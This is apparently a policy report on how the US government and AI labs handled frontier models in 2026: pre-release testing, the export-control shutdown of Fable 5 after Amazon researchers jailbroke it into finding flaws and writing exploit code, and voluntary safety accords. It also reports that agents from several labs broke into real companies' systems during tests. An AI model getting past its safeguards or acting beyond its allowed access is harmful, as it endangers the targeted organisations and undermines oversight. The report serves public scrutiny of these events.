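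Testers may ask for a version of a model with few or no safeguards to measure what it can do, because a model that refuses every hacking request reveals little about its abilities. They test the safeguards by trying to jailbreak the version that the public will use. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations attacked its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that they spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

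Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a release. UK AISI is a research body, not a regulator, and NIST describes CAISI's agreements as collaborations with industry. Their findings can still influence a lab's decision, because a lab that ignored a serious warning would have to explain itself if somebody later used the model in an attack. Both bodies can also alert parts of their governments that have legal powers.

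A good test result does not protect the developer from later government action either. The Miami Herald reported that a person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to deploy it. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, took action that shut the model down. The claim of approval comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear who gave the approval or how formal it was.

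The Trump administration has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, June 2026). This leaves fewer public results from outside testers, which allow the fairest comparisons between labs.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) raised a question about the testers' independence. It reported that the White House had become involved with staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name, and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but a lab may be less open with testers if it thinks their notes go straight to the people who decide whether to restrict its product.

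### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had declined to sign an earlier version of the order. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the one major difference between a leaked draft and the final text is that the government's review period fell from 90 days to 30.

The order's final text, printed in the Federal Register, gave officials until 1 August to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, lead the work. They must consult several others, including the head of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

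The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, among others, before deciding what counts as a covered frontier model. The wording is ambiguous because the phrase "such a determination", which refers to the director's decision, follows both a clause about the threshold and a clause about sharing results with developers. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interprets the phrase as giving the director control over the sharing, which would mean a lab learns its model's results only if the NSA decides to share them.

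Keeping the test secret prevents labs from training models on its questions and attackers from studying them for ideas. But a lab may not know beforehand whether its next model will count as covered, which makes it hard to plan a launch.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the model during this time. The developer and the government choose the partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure.

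The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, and the partners may get it well before the public does. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and general release, so a lab could comply and still give defenders only a few days to find flaws and ship patches. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start is 12 to 24 weeks.

The order also covers defenders who could not at first join the labs' own programmes. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

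### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and help decide which ones to patch first. It launched as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026).

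The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not cover bugs in ordinary software, and each lab scans open-source projects on its own. If two labs find the same flaw, a volunteer maintainer may have to deal with two reports. The clearinghouse could fill this gap by assigning each project to one lab or by merging reports before they reach the maintainer.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how well the clearinghouse works. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists questions that companies had in July, such as how quickly the government would expect them to fix a flaw and whether volunteering would create any obligations. The clearinghouse also depended on legal protections that could lapse. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over the administration's AI records, notes that Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew those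 protections.

### The clause on licensing

The order's section on new models ends by specifying that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery it builds, including a government-managed review window.

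The clause probably changed little, because an order cannot create a licensing system by itself. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing law, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block a licensing system without either. The clause also applies only to its own section of the order, so it does not restrict the government's existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

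### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Their findings reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered those living in the United States, Anthropic's own foreign staff and, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes, citizens of allied countries.

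Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every lab, nobody could release a new model. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

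The government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after a dispute over military use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this history made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

#### The legal basis

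Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department can send one without public notice, so it can act quickly.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in Anthropic's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

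Both uses were new. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export, and that advice was still on its website. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

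The regulation on military intelligence fits the letter especially badly. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services.

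Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, which gave a court little time to decide whether they were lawful.

#### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no help beyond what they could have got from models already on the market.

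These results come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, and the government has published no evidence of its own. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But officials who received the report on 12 June could not have known how much else the technique might unlock. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so a broad jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given Mythos 5's hacking abilities to anyone with an account.

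A short pause for testing would have been easy to defend on those grounds, but a ban based on nationality was not a good way to get one. The ban worked as a pause only because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality and so could not carry it out as written. If it had been able to, American criminals could have kept using the jailbreak while British hospitals lost access.

#### The return of both models

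On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but did not cover Fable 5. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

The model with fewer safeguards came back before the one with more. This makes sense if the government trusted known users more than filters. It could check a list of companies that run critical infrastructure, but not everyone who might try the jailbreak on Fable 5.

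In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned to general release the next day.

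Anthropic also promised the government more access. Before widely releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will let designated agencies test the model and its safeguards, with help from its staff. The company will also notify the government of serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, set aside computing power for government tests and take part in the clearinghouse. Anthropic says some of this continues earlier work, so it is unclear how much the shutdown added.

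The episode also led Anthropic to publish its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. When it did, the company complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. If Anthropic's test results are correct, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the scale's first measure, which rates how much ability an attacker gains.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that before the launch, the company showed the government its plans and the models' abilities. The government then asked OpenAI to start with trusted partners, and OpenAI told officials who they were.

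TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. According to the report, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had raised the national security concerns. The administration reportedly believed that a slower release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

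OpenAI's announcement does not indicate that any law required the company to agree. OpenAI described the limited preview as a request and did not mention an export-control letter. But it received the request while a government order was keeping a rival's main product offline, and it would have known that refusing might lead to a similar order.

OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It described the limited preview as the best route to a wide release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

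GPT-5.6 was below the Critical threshold in OpenAI's own framework. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, its strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The government either used a lower threshold than OpenAI's or was being careful after the trouble with Fable 5. The government's classified benchmark was not due until August, so officials may not have had a settled threshold.

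The model reached the general public on 9 July, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The limited release lasted 13 days, much too short for most maintainers to find a flaw, patch it and get the patch to users. It may have been long enough for intelligence agencies to try the model, which was apparently its main purpose.

### The unpublished framework

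A White House official told Axios on 3 August that the administration had finished its AI framework by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, but they did not plan to publish it.

People who had heard about these meetings described the contents to reporters. The table compares the public order with the accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

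| Question | Order of 2 June | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| What about open-weight models? | No separate rule | Excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release |
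| When does the government get a model? | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | During a 30-day review, in a version as close to launch as possible |
| Who reviews it? | The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting other officials | Officials from several offices |
| How do they protect it? | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security storage, limits on which employees can use it, and detailed logs of who does |
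| Who gets early access next? | Partners whom the developer and the government choose together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The request for nearly finished models is sensible because a model can improve a lot within weeks, as Mythos Preview did between UK AISI's tests. But models also change after release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any threshold should be only a first screen and the government needs ways to detect important changes from later training.

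Smaller labs complained to Fortune that large customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Many of these labs are likely to be outside the framework because their models are less advanced. A bank, for example, may choose a model that federal officials have reviewed over one they have not, even if the review covered only hacking ability.

#### Reasons for the secrecy

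The administration has defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. His distinction is a good one, because a lab could learn who reviews its model, how long they have and how to contest a decision without seeing the test questions.

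The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the records revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

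The refusal still revealed some details, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government pointed to a 24 May draft of the executive order for the legal authority behind the framework and the clearinghouse, but it withheld that draft too.

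Nearly all of the other 28 records are emails to AI labs listing the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies had given it. The emails date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced its limited preview, to 17 September.

The government was therefore still clearing individual customers months after both June interventions had ended. The list omits the names of the labs and models, and it does not show whether the government ever rejected a customer. This last omission matters most, because a government that approves every customer has much less influence over a release than one that often refuses.

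### Is this licensing in practice?

Several critics from different political camps argue that the administration has built a licensing system while denying it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June, presents the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof of a prediction its author made when Trump signed the order, that it would lead to compulsory approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by the national security law site Lawfare (2026), takes a similar view.

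They reason that a formally voluntary rule can still leave a company no real choice. After June, every lab knew that Commerce could take a model off the market on a Friday evening. A lab that skips the review saves at most 30 days but risks losing its main product without warning and for an unknown time. Few companies would take that risk, especially if they also want government contracts.

The administration's main answer is the order itself, which disclaims any licensing requirement and twice describes its arrangements as voluntary. The administration has treated the action against Anthropic as a separate use of export-control law. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, confirmed at a congressional hearing in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and said that the law did not require them to. His answer addresses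 whether Commerce followed the correct procedure, but not the complaint that a lab cannot tell in advance what will trigger such a decision.

Whether "licensing" is the right word depends on the case. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users of Fable 5. OpenAI, by contrast, faced a request, and it released GPT-5.6 to everyone within two weeks. No lab is publicly known to have declined the August framework and released a covered model anyway. If one did so without consequences, the administration's description would be much easier to believe.

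In some ways the present arrangement protects companies less than a licensing law would. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. The present framework is secret, and the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Transformer similarly called the June shutdown the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

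The uncertainty also affects people who support government involvement. In August, a group of US senators wrote to the administration about both interventions. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) acknowledges that officials may have been responding to real security concerns, but warns that even justified interventions can do wider harm. A hospital that relies on a model to check its software needs to know whether it will still have the model next week, even if there is a good reason for a shutdown.

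### Access for allied governments

Allied governments had some access to restricted models before June. UK AISI tested Anthropic's models, and NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had reportedly joined Project Glasswing. Their access depended on agreements with American companies. The export-control letter overrode those agreements and made no exception for allied officials, although Anthropic had just relied on British testers to help show that Fable 5 was safe.

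The timing was awkward because the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning about AI and cybersecurity that same month. The American ban then applied to four of the five countries.

Foreign organisations also waited longer than American ones to regain access to Mythos 5. The 26 June approval covered some US organisations. When Commerce lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about restoring access for the other Glasswing partners, both American and international. No export licence was needed by then, so the government still had informal influence over the partner list after its legal order ended.

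The August framework did not settle whether foreign governments can become trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that allies outside the process would have to guess how it worked. If foreign governments cannot become partners, an American power company could start patching weeks before a European one running the same software. The European company would still benefit from any patch the software's maker released to everyone, but it would have to wait for that patch and could not use the model to check code it had written itself.

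Allied governments have few ways to influence their access to American models. Britain can offer skilled testers, which gives American labs a reason to keep sharing models with UK AISI. A government without such a team can buy access once a model is on general sale, ask Washington to add it to an access list that it cannot see, or use an open-weight model that US officials cannot shut off.

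## What have the labs agreed in public?

The American government keeps its review framework secret, but the labs have made public promises and joint statements. Only the oldest of these includes a promise not to build a model that is too dangerous. In later ones, the labs promised to monitor their models or warned other organisations to prepare. In December 2026, two rival labs announced that they were jointly keeping a discovery secret.

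### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included all six current members of the Frontier Model Forum, as well as xAI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. The commitments therefore covered at least one developer of open-weight models that has never joined the Forum.

Each company agreed to identify the risks of its frontier models, including risks that governments and other outsiders detect, and to decide which levels of risk were unacceptable. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the companies also agreed not to develop models that exceeded those limits. This goes further than a promise not to release such models, because a model that has been built can be stolen even if it is never released.

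The companies were supposed to involve others in setting the limits, but each set its own in its frontier AI framework. Six labs can therefore keep the same promise and still judge a model such as Mythos Preview differently. A company can also change its promise by rewriting its framework, as Anthropic did when it replaced its whole policy in February 2026.

The commitments are voluntary, and the labs face no penalty for breaking them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised this problem at a meeting of government AI safety institutes later in 2024. He wanted governments to make testing mandatory because otherwise "there's nothing to really verify or ensure the companies are really following" their plans, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

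Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, did some verification of their own in the summer of 2025 by running safety tests on each other's publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests. Rivals can evidently test each other's products and publish unflattering results, but these tests came too late to influence the decision to release the models.

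### Break-ins during tests and the August letter

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed within about two months that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, but not a further case that British government testers reported. Meta disclosed an incident in early August. The Indian Express reported Google's case in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

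Each lab made its own announcement. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other labs searched their records because of the first announcement or because of a private warning through the Forum's sharing agreement.

OpenAI said in a report published on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A month later, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised safety concerns months before the first break-in and that executives had dismissed them, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If that is accurate, people at OpenAI saw the danger first, and a faster channel between labs would not have helped Hugging Face.

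The day after OpenAI's report, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, published an open letter on cyber defence. They warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they called for "collective action" to secure critical infrastructure during this "limited window".

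The letter's signatories expected companies to continue building models that are good at both attack and defence. They asked organisations to prepare for those models but did not ask labs to hold them back. OpenAI's public release of Astra seven days later therefore did not contradict the letter, which had no penalties in any case.

Three labs have confirmed a more ambitious plan to create an AI standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is apparently the Standards Authority that Stan described later that month. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, rather than to the latest alarm over AI safety.

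A body that tests models before deployment could affect releases much more directly than the August letter, but the labs were still discussing it.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". He had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

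Four of these companies belong to the Forum, while Nvidia and the frontier lab xAI do not. Amazon and Microsoft, Forum members that sell access to other labs' models through their cloud services, did not sign. No Chinese developer signed.

The accord is one page long, excluding signatures. It sets out four layers of controls and audits, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its wording. "Alignment" in the first layer means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want.

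| Layer | What each company promises | What it still decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas like cybersecurity, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways" | Which abilities are dangerous, and what to do when a model has them |
| Internal checks | To empower a team to ensure that the controls work as intended and that any problems get fixed | Who is on the team, and whether it can stop a launch |
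| Outside audit | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Which auditor to hire, and how much to show it |
| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of directors receive reports from all these teams and ensure that problems get fixed | What the committee does after a bad report |

The phrase "as intended" makes the audit weaker than it sounds, because the accord does not require the auditor to judge whether the controls are good enough. A lab might decide that its filters need to block only well-known jailbreaks. An auditor could then truthfully report that the filters were working as intended, even if a new jailbreak got through every time.

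The first layer covers both training and deployment, but the accord doesn't require a company to achieve a particular test result, wait for a set period or get anyone's permission before releasing a model. A board committee could delay a launch until staff had fixed a problem, or it could have them fix the problem after the launch.

The ban on hacking in "unintended ways" is the most specific promise, and responds to the summer's break-ins. It covers models that act outside their instructions, not customers who deliberately use a model to attack a hospital, for example. The accord addresses such misuse only through its general promise to monitor capabilities.

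The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices as models improve. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they accepted that it might later make sense to turn the measures into law. The meetings could matter more than the four layers if they lead to common thresholds.

#### Praise and objections

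Supporters see the accord as a practical way to raise standards without waiting for legislation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but adds that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. Huang said developers were "moving together as one".

There is a reasonable, if limited, case for the accord. An outside auditor and a board committee could fill two of the gaps the Future of Life Institute found in the labs' frameworks, if the companies set them up properly. Congress was also unlikely to act soon. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered earlier legislative proposals obsolete and consensus "elusive".

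The main objection to the accord is that nobody enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. A broken public promise can sometimes count as deception. The accord did not take that power away, but a company would have more reason to worry if Trump had mentioned the commission.

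Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, also objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is the more serious problem, because even a strict enforcer could do little with a promise whose main terms each company defines for itself.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks. Courts may impose some of that liability. Duball describes a California class action over the Hugging Face break-in, whose plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is not excused because its models acted autonomously. If they win, labs will have a financial reason to contain their models, whether or not they have signed an agreement.

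Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, while Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. The accord Amodei signed did not include the mandatory testing he had wanted two years earlier.

### Withholding weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The two labs are withholding the details, which is the clearest public case of rivals jointly keeping a dangerous capability from the public.

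A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method is harder to deal with than an ordinary zero-day. A maintainer can often patch a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but if the method is weak, every program that uses it may have to switch to another, which can take large organisations years. Depending on the method, an attacker who has stored encrypted messages might still be able to read them after the switch.

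#### What the labs disclosed

The labs told the US government about their discoveries first. They say they did so "promptly" and then consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The public learned of the discoveries from the government on 2 December, three days before the labs confirmed making them.

The government's announcements were confusing. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said that American AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA, speaking on its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may be compatible, since a threat can be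 significant without being immediate. But according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), markets were rattled by the end of the week, when the labs and the government issued statements to calm people.

The labs disclosed in their statement that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their systems to those standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems earlier. Other organisations can therefore start protecting themselves by making the same move, without knowing what is wrong with their present systems.

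#### What they withheld

The labs did not name any algorithm, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when Mythos Preview helped its researchers find two attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but only in a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other cryptographers and gave attackers little. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on, which probably explains why Anthropic was less open about them.

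Keeping the algorithms secret makes it harder for attackers to know where to look, but also for defenders to plan. A bank with hundreds of systems would like to replace the weak ones first, but if it doesn't know which algorithms are weak, it has to migrate every system or guess which ones to replace.

In the last sentence of the statement, both companies say they are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is the closest the statement comes to a release decision. It restricts what customers can do with a product, but neither lab promised to delay or withhold a model. They also did not mention any outside check on the new safeguards or any consequence if one of them published the findings early.

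Each lab needs the other to keep its methods secret, because if one published them, the other's secrecy would protect nobody. But secrecy was also easier here than in an ordinary release decision. The findings were not a product, so neither company gave up obvious sales by withholding them, and both were already talking to the same government. It is much less clear that they would jointly withhold a model that customers were waiting to buy.

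#### What remains unknown

It is still unclear which algorithms are weak and how much computing power an attack would need. The Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The statement leaves open whether the findings affect elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects bitcoin transactions.

The public also does not know whether the two labs found the same weaknesses, how long each waited before telling the government, or when they learned of each other's work. The answers would show how much the labs coordinated. If they contacted each other first, they were cooperating on their own initiative, but if officials put them in touch, the government did most of the coordinating.

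According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), American officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which judged the discovery new and valid and agreed that it concerned algorithms now in use. Other countries may have received similar briefings, but organisations outside the US and Britain cannot assume their governments know more than the public does.

The labs accept that secrecy will not last forever. They note that American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Withholding the findings therefore mainly gives people time to change their systems. The labs have not said when they would publish the details or who would decide.

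### Proposals for a shared limit on capability

While keeping these findings secret, the two companies were publicly discussing a much broader kind of restraint. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

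This would be the first shared limit on how capable a model may be, but it needs a measure that every lab accepts. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has now suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If the text has *N* tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, then:

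perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and a lab can track it while a model is training. It also doesn't suddenly stop being useful when models get full marks, as many hacking tests have.

On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he also argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

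The last two objections are easy to underestimate. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks such as breaking into a network without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab whose model had reached the perplexity limit could therefore give it more of this training and make it more dangerous without exceeding the limit.

Even honest labs could get different figures for equally good models, because they divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose one model splits a passage into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 10. Another splits it into 250 tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability. Its perplexity is 10^(200/250), or about 6.3, so it looks much better although it predicted the passage equally well. Labs could solve this by measuring per character instead of per token, but they would still have to agree on which texts to use and keep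 those texts out of their training data.

Perplexity is an especially poor guide to hacking ability. Google built its first cyber models on its smaller, cheaper Flash line. Such a model could probably stay under a general limit that stopped a larger model that is worse at finding security flaws. A shared limit would therefore need to be combined with cyber thresholds, which the labs have not agreed on either.

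The proposal does not yet have signatories, a numerical limit or a penalty for exceeding it. An agreement to hold back better products could also cause legal trouble, since subscribers have already sued four AI companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down. Kaplan's offer to collaborate on measurement is a more modest step. If the labs calculated perplexity the same way on the same texts, they could learn how closely it tracks hacking ability before anyone had to stop at a limit.

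## What does competition law allow rival labs to agree?

Calculating perplexity in the same way only lets Anthropic and OpenAI compare measurements. American competition law, usually called antitrust law, treats a promise to each other to stop at a certain figure much more harshly, because it limits what they will sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes agreements "in restraint of trade" illegal, even when the rivals have good intentions.

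### How courts judge an agreement between rivals

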